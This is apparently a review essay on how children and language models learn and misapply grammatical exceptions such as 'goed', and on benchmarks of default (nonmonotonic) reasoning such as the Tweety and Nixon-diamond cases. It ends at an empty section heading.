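The early period without errors could be an accident of sampling, since rare errors may not show up in a short record. Marcus and colleagues tested this by assuming that each child's error rate *p* never changed, so that the chance of the first *n* irregular forms all being correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adam used 424 correct forms before his first error, and at his overall error rate of 1.7% the chance of that is about 0.0006. For Sarah's run of 253, the chance is about 0.0004. Both children did get worse, and they made errors on verbs they had used correctly before, including 15 of the 23 verbs that Adam overregularized. For Eve and two other children,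 the early records were too short to settle the question.

Children stop overregularizing slowly. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say “breaked”?*, gives rates of 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders and 1% for fourth graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities, but this is a rough estimate based on a guess at how often adults make speech errors of any kind.

Part of the U-shaped curve comes from the scoring. Very young children often leave the verb unmarked, as in "Yesterday I come". Marcus and colleagues' formula ignores these forms because a child who does not yet mark tense has not chosen between "came" and "comed". That is reasonable for their purpose, but children who do not yet overregularize still make mistakes, and their early performance would look poor if unmarked verbs counted as errors.

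A low average error rate can also hide a period of frequent errors. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, recorded one boy, Brian, for 330 hours between the ages of two and four. For much of that time the recordings captured 8–10% of everything he said, compared with 1–2% in earlier studies. His overall overregularization rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one sample just before he turned three. That higher figure is uncertain because each of the 50 samples contained only about 27 irregular past forms on average. But he made errors in every sample for months, and he overregularized some verbs after hearing and using the correct form hundreds of times.

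Maratsos (2000) argues in *More overregularizations after all* that pooling all verbs also hides errors, because a few very common verbs dominate the total. For example, Abe used "say" in the past tense 280 times and made three errors. He used 40 other verbs fewer than ten times each, for a total of 152 uses, and overregularized 89 of them (59%). "Say" alone therefore counts almost twice as much towards his overall rate as those 40 verbs together. Marcus and colleagues set such rare verbs aside because one error changes a verb's rate so much, but Maratsos avoids that problem by grouping them.

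### A rule with stored exceptions

Marcus and colleagues explain the errors with a rule and a memory. The rule adds "-ed" to any verb. The memory holds irregular forms such as "sang", and retrieving one blocks the rule. If retrieval fails, the speaker applies the rule and says "singed". Adults can make the same error with the obsolete verb "shend", meaning "to shame". Its past tense is "shent", but a person who has never heard that form will say "shended".

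This account explains the U-shaped curve without supposing that the child forgets anything. A child who can't retrieve an irregular past form leaves the verb unmarked before learning the rule and adds "-ed" after learning it. The timing fits, because Adam marked the past tense of regular verbs in 8% of the places that required it before his first overregularization and in 73% afterwards. As the child hears "sang" more often, retrieval becomes more reliable and the errors fade.

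The account also predicts that children will make fewer errors on verbs they hear often. Marcus correlated the frequency of each verb in parents' speech with the child's error rate on it. The correlation was negative, as predicted, in 18 of 19 children, and averaged −0.34. This is direct evidence that rarer exceptions are easier to miss, at least in children.

Doubly marked forms such as "ated" need a further assumption, because the child has clearly retrieved "ate". Marcus and colleagues suggest that the child sometimes retrieves the word without the information that it is past tense, and then adds "-ed" as if it were a stem. Hein and colleagues propose instead that children prefer one piece of a word for each piece of meaning. "Eated" fits this preference, with "eat" for the action and "-ed" for the past, while "ated" marks the past twice. That would explain why "eated" errors were more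 than four times as common, although a correlation between the preference and the number of errors cannot establish which mental process produced either form. "Ated" matters for tests of exceptions because the learner has found the exceptional form and still applies the default to it.

### One mechanism for regular and irregular verbs

Other researchers think that children form every unfamiliar past tense by analogy with similar words in memory, without needing a separate rule. A child might say "knew" because "know" resembles "throw" and "blow", or "knowed" because it resembles "show" and "glow".

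In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small neural network that linked the sounds of a verb's stem to the sounds of its past tense and adjusted the strength of the links after each mistake. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, only two of them regular, and it learned them all. When they added 410 more verbs, which brought the regular share to 80%, the network began to overregularize the irregular verbs it had already learned. With more training it recovered, so a single mechanism with no stored rule had produced a U-shaped learning curve.

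Marcus and colleagues object that children's vocabularies do not change so abruptly. In speech samples from Adam, Eve and Sarah, regular verbs made up about half of the vocabulary before, during and after the onset of errors. Marcus adds that if analogy with regular verbs caused the errors, children should make more of them on irregular verbs that sound like many regular ones, as "feel" sounds like "heal" and "peel", but these verbs were no more prone to error than others.

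Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense*, tested the same prediction with invented verbs, so that children could not rely on memory of the particular word. They showed 72 children, 18 in each of four age groups between three and ten, animations of animals performing new actions, and asked what the animal did yesterday. The 40 verbs varied in how closely they resembled existing regular verbs. The closer the resemblance, the more likely the children were to give the verb a regular past tense instead of an irregular one. A rule that applies to every verb alike predicts no such effect. The result held under two measures of similarity (*p* = 0.019 and *p* < 0.001), and the effect was at least as strong in the youngest children as in the oldest.

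The effect rests on few irregular answers. Children gave an irregular form in about 4% of the 2,880 trials, and 94% of the past forms they produced were regular. The three- and four-year-olds produced a past form in fewer than a third of their trials. They often said something like "bizes" instead, and the analysis excluded such answers. Blything and colleagues also acknowledge that a modified rule account, in which speakers store some regular forms as well, could accommodate the finding, and they regard that account as almost indistinguishable from their own. The study is therefore strong evidence against a rule that ignores similarity, but weaker evidence against a mixture of rule and analogy.

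Maratsos proposes that the correct and overregularized forms compete. A child who knows both "came" and "comed" accepts both, and drops "comed" only after hearing "came" often enough. For a common verb this could take a few weeks, which sparse recordings would mostly miss. Low average error rates therefore fit competition as well as blocking. Competition more easily explains long periods of error on familiar verbs, like Brian's. But it does not require a neural network, since a speaker could also weigh a rule against a stored form.

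Modern neural models of the past tense have reopened the dispute. In *Falling Through the Gaps*, Beser (2021) doubts that these models learn a single productive rule.

### How many exceptions a rule can have

None of these accounts says when a child should treat a pattern as a rule in the first place. The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle gives a numerical answer. A rule that applies to *N* words survives only if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

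*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*

The threshold comes from comparing how long a speaker would take to produce a word's form with and without a rule. Without a rule, the speaker would search a list of all *N* words, starting with the most common. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Multiplying each word's position by its probability and adding the results gives an average search of about *N* / ln *N* steps. With a rule, the speaker would check all *e* exceptions before applying the rule to a regular word. The rule therefore saves time only while *e* stays below roughly *N* / ln *N*.

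Marcus reports that 86% of the 1,000 most frequent English verbs are regular, which leaves about 140 exceptions. The limit for 1,000 verbs is 144 (1,000 divided by its natural logarithm, 6.91), so "-ed" just qualifies as a rule. A learner who knows only ten verbs can tolerate four exceptions, so "-ed" is not yet a rule if eight of the ten are irregular, as in the network's first ten verbs. The tolerable share of exceptions shrinks as the vocabulary grows, from about 43% of ten words to 22% of 100 and 14% of 1,000. The principle counts different words and ignores how often each occurs, whereas the frequency explanation of missed exceptions depends on how often a learner meets each one.

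Testing the principle requires estimating a child's whole vocabulary, including words that nobody recorded. If half of Adam's verbs were irregular, as the samples suggest, the limit would rule out "-ed" for any vocabulary larger than seven verbs, yet Adam overregularized. The principle can still be right, because recordings miss many rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so his true share of regular verbs was probably higher.

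German plurals raise another problem for Yang's Tolerance Principle. The ending "-s" applies to fewer than 10% of German nouns, but speakers use it for names and borrowed words, so it behaves like a default. Its exceptions far exceed the principle's threshold when all nouns are counted together. Yang answers that learners divide words into classes and apply the threshold within each one. That makes the principle more flexible, but also harder to refute unless the researcher fixes the classes in advance.

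### Holding back the default

A child might also know the irregular form and still fail to suppress the regular one. Ibbotson and Kearvell-White (2015), in *Inhibitory Control Predicts Grammatical Ability*, tested this on 81 five-year-olds. In one task, the children had to say "sun" when they saw a picture of a moon and "moon" when they saw a sun, which requires holding back the obvious answer. In the other task, they completed sentences such as "Every day I fly, yesterday I ..." The researchers also recorded each child's age and vocabulary score.

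Each additional mistake on the sun and moon task was associated with 1.25 times the odds of a verb error, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.55 (*p* = 0.021). For an average child and an average verb, the estimated chance of a verb error was 76% with five mistakes on the task and 80% with six. Age and vocabulary added too little to stay in the final statistical model.

The link is modest, and the lower end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no link. The researchers also chose the final model using the same data from which they calculated its *p*-value, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is. Ibbotson and Kearvell-White acknowledge that both tasks require spoken answers, so some other skill with language or general attention could explain the correlation. They did not train children's inhibition to see whether verb errors fell, and a correlation alone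 cannot show that weak inhibition causes these errors. If it does, the child retrieves the exception but uses the default anyway, whereas in the blocking account the child cannot retrieve the exception at that moment.

### Borrowing the method

Invented words test a learner's rule separately from its memory, and invented material can do the same outside grammar, as with the fictional law on spacecraft certification that Simpson and colleagues gave to Claude. But a wug test alone cannot measure missed exceptions, because an invented verb has no correct irregular form. The tester has to supply one, for example by telling the learner that the man who ricks "rought" yesterday, and then ask for the past tense later. Varying how often the learner sees "rought" would test the effect of frequency directly, because the rare and common exceptions would not differ in meaning or difficulty. Invented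 items still resemble real ones, as Berko's adults showed when they turned "bing" into "bang". Testers should measure that resemblance, as Blything and colleagues did.

To measure the error rate per opportunity, testers need to define what counts as an opportunity and test enough cases. If the true error rate is 2.5%, they need 119 exception cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They should also report rates separately for common and rare exceptions, since an average like Abe's can combine near-perfect performance on "say" with failure on most rare verbs.

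A single test also cannot show whether a learner is improving. Pauls, Macha and Petermann (2013), in *U-Shaped Development*, describe a study of aiming movements in which children aged four and a half, five and a half, and eight and a half were equally accurate. They warn that tests at widely spaced ages can miss a U-shaped curve. Researchers can test a language model repeatedly by running the same exception cases on copies saved at many points during training. Refusals and unusable answers belong in a separate column, because leaving them out, as the formula leaves out "Yesterday I come", can make an early version look more accurate than it is.

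## Irregular and exceptional grammar in language models

Children's errors show that a learner can know an exception and still apply the default. It is harder to tell whether language models over-apply grammatical patterns in the same way, because the web text they are trained on contains lists of irregular verbs and probably errors such as "goed". Researchers therefore study small networks whose training text they control, invented words, and restrictions that few grammar books state, such as which English verbs cannot form a passive.

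### The past-tense debate

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network produced overregularized verbs without a stored rule, and Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized it at length in 1988. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) summarize the dispute in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. It also made errors that they considered unlike children's, such as the blend "ated" and the irregular "pang" for "pinged". The criticism of blends now looks weaker, since Hein and colleagues found hundreds of them in children's speech.

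Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network represented words. It broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds and did not record their order. The network could not have distinguished "algal" (straight) from "algalgal" (ramrod straight) in the Australian language Oykangand, because both words contain the same groups.

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the experiment with the type of network then used for machine translation, which reads a verb's sounds in order and produces the past tense one sound at a time. They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held back a fifth for tuning and testing. The network learned 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training data and correctly inflected 98.9% of the regular verbs in the test set. It got 28.6% of the irregular test verbs right, and all its errors on them were overregularizations such as "throwed".

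The low score on irregular test verbs reflects missing knowledge of the exceptions more than a failure to apply them, because the network was not trained on those verbs. A speaker who had never heard "threw" might well say "throwed" too. Most of the irregular forms the network got right were prefixed versions of verbs it had learned, such as "retold".

The network also changed its answers during training. It gave "clinged" as the past tense of "cling" on the fifth pass through the data, "clung" on the eleventh, "clinged" again on the fourteenth and "clung" on the eighteenth. The psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman had described a similar pattern, in which each irregular verb switches between the two forms at its own pace. This looks more like Brian's months of mixed forms than the single dip of the textbook U-shaped curve.

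### Invented words

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave 160 adults and six models a written wug test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made 30 nouns per language by changing a consonant in a real word, which gave English items such as "bocket" and "capkin". Each item described one sottle, for example, appearing in a garden, then a second one, and asked for the plural.

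People gave the expected plural 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. Four models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, scored 100% in Spanish, as Mistral did in English. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, failed almost completely. With BERT excluded, the models and the people did not differ significantly overall, and the models did better in English. Some human errors were typing slips or stray words such as "yes".

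All the expected answers were regular plurals, so this test can detect false exceptions but not missed ones. Both people and models sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", by analogy with "fungi", and the scoring counted this as wrong. The error shows that models, like Berko's adults, extend irregular patterns to new words.

Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the number of people who speak a language, their proxy for the amount of training text, predicts model accuracy better than grammatical complexity does. They tested four languages, which is too few to establish this, and the models did better in Spanish than in English even though English has about three times as many speakers.

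Invented verbs can also show whether a learner extends an irregular pattern correctly. The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pon-" in "pones" (you put) but "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and throughout the present subjunctive, which Spanish uses for wishes and doubts, among other things. No shared sound or meaning explains why these particular forms go together. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on verbs with and without this pattern.

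Experimenters varied the share of irregular verbs in the models' training data. When 10% were irregular, every model did better on new regular verbs than on new irregular ones. When 90% were irregular, the models got 88–90% of the irregular forms right but only 24–29% of the regular ones. The models had no built-in preference for the regular pattern and did badly on whichever type was rare. This strongly supports the frequency hypothesis because the experimenters controlled the mix.

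Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues then compared the models with 107 native speakers on 15 invented verbs. Each speaker saw two forms of a verb whose stem alternated, for example between "bus-" and "but-", and had to supply a third. The table shows how often the speakers and the models whose training data contained 10% irregular verbs produced the expected stem.

| | "I" form | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
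| Native speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three models that read grammatical labels as an unordered set | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two models that read the labels in sequence with the letters | 47–50% | 47–50% |

On average, each of these models scored higher than the speakers (43–49% against 33%), but none reproduced the speakers' preference for the "I" form. The invented verbs used consonant changes that do not occur in Spanish, so the unfamiliar sounds, rather than the pattern, may have caused some of the models' trouble. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which neural networks' answers on invented words matched people's poorly.

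### Choosing between "a" and "an"

English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound. Spelling usually predicts the sound, but "hour" and "university" are exceptions. A model that reads only text has no direct access to sounds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three small open models nevertheless choose the right article.

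A model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. Kim and Lee trained a simple classifier on these numbers to separate words that take "a" from words that take "an", using only ordinary words such as "banana" and "apple". They then tested it on the exceptions, all of which a classifier relying on spelling would get wrong. It got 41 of 41 right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

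The models could have learned each real word's type from phrases such as "an hour". To test whether the models could apply the distinction to new words, Kim and Lee generated 500 artificial lists of numbers resembling those of real words, and changed only the part that the classifier used. As this part moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, each model's choice shifted from "a" to "an". So a model can learn a word's type from its training text, as with "an hour", and then choose the article with a general mechanism that works for any word.

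A model has to produce "a" or "an" before it produces the next word. Kim and Lee found that a model's internal state at that point already predicts the next word, and that changing whether the predicted word starts with a vowel or consonant sound reversed the article in up to 84–90% of cases.

However, when they asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, the same change had only a weak and inconsistent effect. A model can therefore apply a distinction it cannot state, and it can also state an exception without applying it. Testers who rely on direct questions could underestimate what a small model knows.

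### Rare irregular forms

Current large models rarely get common irregular verbs wrong, so any overregularization should show up mainly in rare forms. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tracked ten generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Irregular verb forms in English fell by 42.7%. Rare forms disappeared first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. Children also make more of these errors on rarer verbs. But small errors accumulate when models are repeatedly trained on model output, so the study's figures do not show how often a single model trained on human text would write "wringed".

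Errors can also come mostly from one small group of words. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) trained two kinds of network to form the Japanese past tense. One type of irregular verb made up less than 1% of the data but caused 30–43% of the remaining errors, most of them involving doubled consonants. Removing that type from the data improved performance on new verbs more than removing all irregular verbs did. Rarity alone therefore does not explain the errors, and an average over all irregular verbs would have hidden their source.

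Evidence from copies of a model saved during training is more limited. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) lists 24 grammatical contrasts that a model got right early in training and continued to get right, including the rule that verbs such as "smile" have no passive. For half of them, the frequency of short word sequences correctly predicted the model's preference. Because the list includes only lasting successes, it cannot show how often a model's performance drops and then recovers in a U-shaped pattern.

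### Verbs that sound wrong in the passive

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They cannot have learned this just from never hearing "was lasted by", because they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" without having heard "was defenestrated by" either. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested how a learner could tell the two kinds of verb apart.

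They first measured what speakers accept by asking 84 people to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100, and excluded 24 who failed the attention checks. The average rating fell by 61.9 points from active to passive for verbs of duration such as "last", but by only 8.9 for ordinary verbs such as "hit". It fell by 8.4 for a group of verbs that linguists had listed as exceptions, including "emit" and "radiate".

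Leong and Linzen then trained five GPT-2-style models on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker encounters by adolescence. They measured each model's drop as the difference between the log probabilities it gave to the active and passive sentences. Averaged by verb, the models' drops correlated with people's at 0.91. For individual sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.65, compared with a maximum expected correlation of 0.93 given how consistently people rated the sentences. A simple program that counted sequences of up to three words reached 0.68 by verb, so short phrases contain much, but not all, of the information.

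The models did much worse on an older set of ratings for 475 verbs, where the correlation by verb was 0.42. They penalized the passives of "serve" and "fit" too heavily and the passive of "last" too lightly. People's ratings were less consistent in that set, but this explains only part of the gap.

In the training text, "drop" occurred 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 times in the passive, while "last" occurred 723 times in the active and only four times in the passive. Leong and Linzen deleted all but 18 passives of "drop", so that its ratio of passives to actives matched that of "last", and trained new models on the altered text. In all 12 pairs of verbs they tested this way, the altered verb's passive became less acceptable to the models, while other verbs did not change significantly. But the altered verb's passive usually remained much more acceptable than that of the verb it was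 matched to. Frequency is therefore one cause of the models' judgments but not the only one.

Another theory holds that a verb allows the passive if its action affects its object, as dropping a cup does. Leong and Linzen replaced "dropped" with "lasted" in many active sentences, so that "last" appeared with the kinds of subjects and objects typical of "drop". Across three such verbs, the passives became more acceptable, but the effect was consistent only for "cost" and "resemble". Most uses of "last" have no object, so the replacement changed at most 9.1% of its occurrences.

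**An invented verb.** Leong and Linzen added up to 2,000 active sentences with a new verb and no passives. The more often the models saw the verb, the less acceptable they rated its passive. This suggests an answer to the puzzle of "defenestrate", since a learner who has seen a verb only a few times has much less evidence against its passive than one who has seen "last" hundreds of times.

The invented verb also appeared either in sentences where the action strongly affected something, such as a murder, or in sentences where it did not. Its passive was slightly less acceptable when the action strongly affected something (*p* = 0.049). Leong and Linzen count this as support for the theory about meaning, but the theory predicts the opposite, so only the second experiment supports it.

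### Learning what not to say

Children also say things like "Mom laughed the baby", extending the pattern of "Dad boiled the water" to a verb that does not allow it. Parents rarely correct such sentences, yet children stop producing them. On one account, called entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh" counts as evidence against the error. The experiments with "drop" tested a version of this account. On another account, called preemption, the main evidence is the sentence people use instead, "Mom made the baby laugh". Preemption resembles the way "went" blocks "goed".

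Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, found evidence for preemption in models. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". Across 80 verbs that take a recipient, the gap in probability between the two forms correlated with human judgments at 0.79 for LLaMA-2 7B, and agreement generally rose with model size. When they trained GPT-2 further with the accepted form three times as common, the gap widened by 0.73 bits per word (one bit is a factor of two in probability). Tripling the rejected form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits.

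The effect of model size is not consistent across studies. Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found that the smallest GPT-2 matched people's judgments of the passive better than the three larger versions did.

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, point out that the gap Guo and colleagues measure widens whenever the accepted sentence becomes more probable, even if the rejected one stays equally probable. Wang and colleagues therefore measured only the rejected sentence's probability. They trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and carers, and compared two altered versions of the text for each of six verbs. One version lacked every sentence of the "made me laugh" kind, and the other lacked the same number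 of other sentences with that verb.

If preemption worked, models that never saw "made me laugh" should have assigned "Tom laughed me" a higher probability than models that did. For most verbs, the probability of the equivalent error was lower instead. A small effect in the predicted direction appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed the "made me laugh" type of sentence for all verbs at once. They suggest that the models learn from verbs such as "boil", which occur in both patterns, that the two patterns go together, so seeing "made me laugh" makes "laughed me" more likely. The models still assigned "made me laugh" a higher probability than "laughed me", so something other than preemption led them to avoid the error.

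### How far the parallel with children goes

Rare exceptions are the most vulnerable both in children's speech and in models trained on other models' text, and this is the strongest similarity between children and networks. Networks also switch between right and wrong forms of the same verb, as children do.

Models also make errors in a similar direction to children, but the reason may differ. Children say "comed" far more often than they say "pang" for "pinged". Kirov and Cotterell's network also overregularized irregular verbs, and its few errors on regular verbs were small vowel changes such as "thun" for "thinned". But the Spanish models applied the irregular pattern to regular verbs once most of their training verbs were irregular. Children over-apply "-ed" even when only about half their recorded verbs are regular. They may therefore favour a default more than the counts alone would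 justify, unless the recordings miss too many regular verbs.

A single verb form from a large model is weak evidence of whether the model applies a rule or recognizes an exception to it. The model may have copied "goed" from parents' anecdotes or linguistics articles on the web, whereas children almost never hear it from adults. It may also produce "went" correctly because it has memorized a very common word. Wang and colleagues' models could not have produced "goed", because their vocabulary did not contain it. Small networks resemble children in which exceptions they miss, but nobody has shown that they miss them for the same reason. Current large models make so few errors on common verbs that there is even less to compare with children's errors.

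### Rules or flexible constructions

Some linguists would reject the distinction between rules and exceptions. In construction grammar, a language consists of learned pairings of form and meaning, which speakers gradually extend to new uses. "Sneeze" normally takes no object, but speakers accept "She sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", an example from the linguist Adele Goldberg that Wang and colleagues cite. On this view, a model that produces an unusual sentence may be using language as people do, and a test that marks the sentence as a missed exception applies the wrong standard.

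Leong and Linzen collected human ratings of a passive sentence about the length of a speech. Scores for "took" spread almost evenly across the scale, and those for "required" split into two groups, so it would be unfair to mark a model right or wrong on such sentences. But scores for "lasted" clustered near zero, and adult speakers agree that "goed" is wrong. Testers can therefore mark models right or wrong on forms that speakers agree on, and compare models with the full range of human ratings on the rest.

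## Exceptions stated in the premises

A test that states both the default rule and the exception in the prompt measures reasoning with little interference from gaps in the model's knowledge. Such gaps are hard to rule out in tests of grammar. Most tests that state the exception borrow their examples and answer keys from logicians, who worked out the right answers long before language models existed.

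### Why classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion

In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, a conclusion follows from some premises if it is true in every possible situation where the premises are true. A new premise can only rule some of those situations out. The conclusion was true in all of them, so it is still true in the ones that remain. Logicians call this property monotony:

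if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

Γ and Δ are sets of premises, φ is the conclusion, and ⊢ means "proves".

Suppose that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. In classical logic, we can prove that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, we can still prove that she flies, but we can also prove that she doesn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the premises are now useless. Rewriting the rule as "all birds except penguins fly" isn't enough, because ostriches and birds with broken wings don't fly either. We would have to rule out every such case before concluding that Tweety flies.

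Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His rule for birds is

Bird(*x*) : Fly(*x*) / Fly(*x*)

which means that if *x* is a bird, and nothing we believe contradicts *x* flying, we may conclude that *x* flies. The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the slash is the justification, and the part after the slash is the consequent. We have to know the prerequisite, but the justification only has to be consistent with everything else. Learning that Tweety cannot fly makes the justification fail, and the conclusion goes with it.

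The formula does not settle what happens when "penguins don't fly" is itself a default. Whichever rule we apply first blocks the other, so default logic permits two sets of beliefs, one in which Tweety flies and one in which she doesn't. People choose the second at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls the reason the Specificity Principle: when two defaults conflict, the one about the narrower class wins, and penguins are a kind of bird. We can build this into Reiter's notation by expanding the justification:

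Bird(*x*) : Fly(*x*) ∧ ¬Penguin(*x*) / Fly(*x*)

This version of the default rule does not apply to any bird that we know to be a penguin, but somebody has to add each exception to each default by hand.

Specificity can't resolve a conflict between two defaults when neither class contains the other. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. A credulous reasoner derives both conclusions as alternatives and may then choose between them on other grounds. A skeptical reasoner draws neither conclusion, and most tests of language models adopt this answer.

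Shop policies can contain the same conflict. Suppose loyalty-card holders may normally return opened goods, but nobody may normally return clearance goods. A card holder brings back an opened clearance kettle. Neither clause is an exception to the other, so a model that confidently grants or refuses the refund is relying on a priority that the policy doesn't state.

### Twenty patterns, yes or no

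Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns from this literature. They wrote one example of each by hand, generated 19 more with Claude 2, and checked and corrected the results. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no", so guessing would score 50%. Some of the patterns look like this:

| Pattern | Premises | Can we defeasibly infer this? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain default | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies | Yes |
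| Defeated default | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly. | Tweety flies | No |
| Penguin Principle | All penguins are birds. Birds fly, but penguins don't. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly | Yes |
| Nixon diamond | Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not. | Nixon is a pacifist | No |
| Independence | Dogs have four legs and are hairy. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy | Yes |
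| Defeasible modus tollens | Adults have driving licenses. Mary has none. | Mary isn't an adult | Yes |

Each example also had a version with invented words, such as one about "zarpies" that live in the ocean, to guard against memorized answers. The rates at which models answered "yes" to the real and invented versions had an average correlation of 0.95, so the models were responding mainly to the form of the argument. The main score covers 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard as uncontroversial.

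Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, while seven models scored near chance and Code Llama 34B scored 6.5%, far below chance. The 28 models did well on the defeated default, averaging 87%. The stronger models' scores varied on the Nixon diamond, with the Claude models above 80% and versions of GPT-4 ranging from below chance to 100%.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken then asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by 11.1 points on average. Fourteen did worse and four did better, including one version of GPT-4o that gained 17.4 points. Three older open models each lost between 33 and 42 points, and without them the average fall is about 6 points. The two strongest models lost 7.6 and 0.3 points.

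Some errors come from rejecting a conclusion merely because an exception is possible. In one question, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, and that Frank doesn't drink nectar. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably does, but then answered "no" because this could turn out to be false. This is a false exception, since Frank not drinking nectar is no reason to doubt that Henry does. The model also misunderstood the question, which asked for a conclusion that might later prove wrong.

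Another response in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's list of errors should be labelled differently. GPT-4 read "Snerfs are happy" as a claim about every snerf, found that this clashed with "Quandles are not happy", and answered that we cannot infer that snerfs who are quandles are happy. GPT-4 misread the rule, but "no" is the right answer by their own key, because the example is a Nixon diamond with invented words.

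**"Birds fly" and "all birds fly".** Linguists call a sentence like "Birds fly" a generic, a generalization that remains true despite exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether models distinguish it from "All birds fly". They asked whether the conclusion *deductively* follows, meaning that it must be true if the premises are true. "Chuck is cute" deductively follows from "All cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", but not from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat".

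On this simple pattern, models correctly rejected the generic version only 25.1% of the time and correctly accepted the "all" version 74.8% of the time. They therefore accepted the conclusion about 75% of the time with or without "all". Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that a general preference for "yes" would produce the same numbers, so the result does not prove that the models read "cats" as "all cats".

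Their results on some other patterns are harder to interpret. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, the premises contradict each other, so in classical logic they entail every statement, including that Tweety flies. The expected answer is therefore "yes". Models gave that answer only 7% of the time, but few people would give it either.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken call for tests of newer models trained specifically to reason before answering. The fall in accuracy may not occur in those models.

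### Exceptions and the rule itself

An exception should change what we conclude about Tweety, but it should not make us give up the rule that birds fly. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open models whether generics such as "Birds fly" were true, then added a sentence and asked again about the ones each model had accepted. After "Penguins don't fly", agreement fell significantly in every model. On a set of abstract generics such as "Birds have property P", it fell to zero in four of them. But agreement also fell after a supporting example such as "Owls fly", and after unrelated sentences, so much of the drop may come from being asked twice. Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' response to exceptions as similar to people's, although they report that people continue to accept "Birds fly".

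*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) instead tests whether models can tell if new information strengthens a conclusion, weakens it or leaves it unchanged. In one of its roughly 95,000 questions, cats sleep in trees and a "wumox" is a cat, which supports the conclusion that wumoxes sleep in trees. Learning that leopards also sleep in trees strengthens the conclusion, learning that cheetahs don't weakens it, and learning that dogs don't is irrelevant. The best of 12 models reached an F1 score of about 0.64 out of 1. F1 combines how many cases of each kind a model finds with how often its labels are right. Models generally did better with information that strengthened the conclusion than with information that weakened it, which fits a tendency to miss exceptions.

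### Conflicts in layers

Exceptions can also depend on one another. *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) turns formal rules into sentences about invented creatures called Arkons. One creature is typically an Arkon unless a second one is, and the second is typically an Arkon unless a third one is. A model must work through the layers in order, as in an exception chain, to tell whether the last conclusion holds.

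GPT-4o was tested on eight sets of rules, each in four versions. Seven of the 32 answers contained errors, and six of them came from the two layered sets, in which the conflicts depend on each other. The test is too small to give a reliable error rate. GPT-4o correctly handled every version of a long chain of rules without conflicts, and of a set in which explicit priorities resolved every conflict.

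### Revising an answer during a conversation

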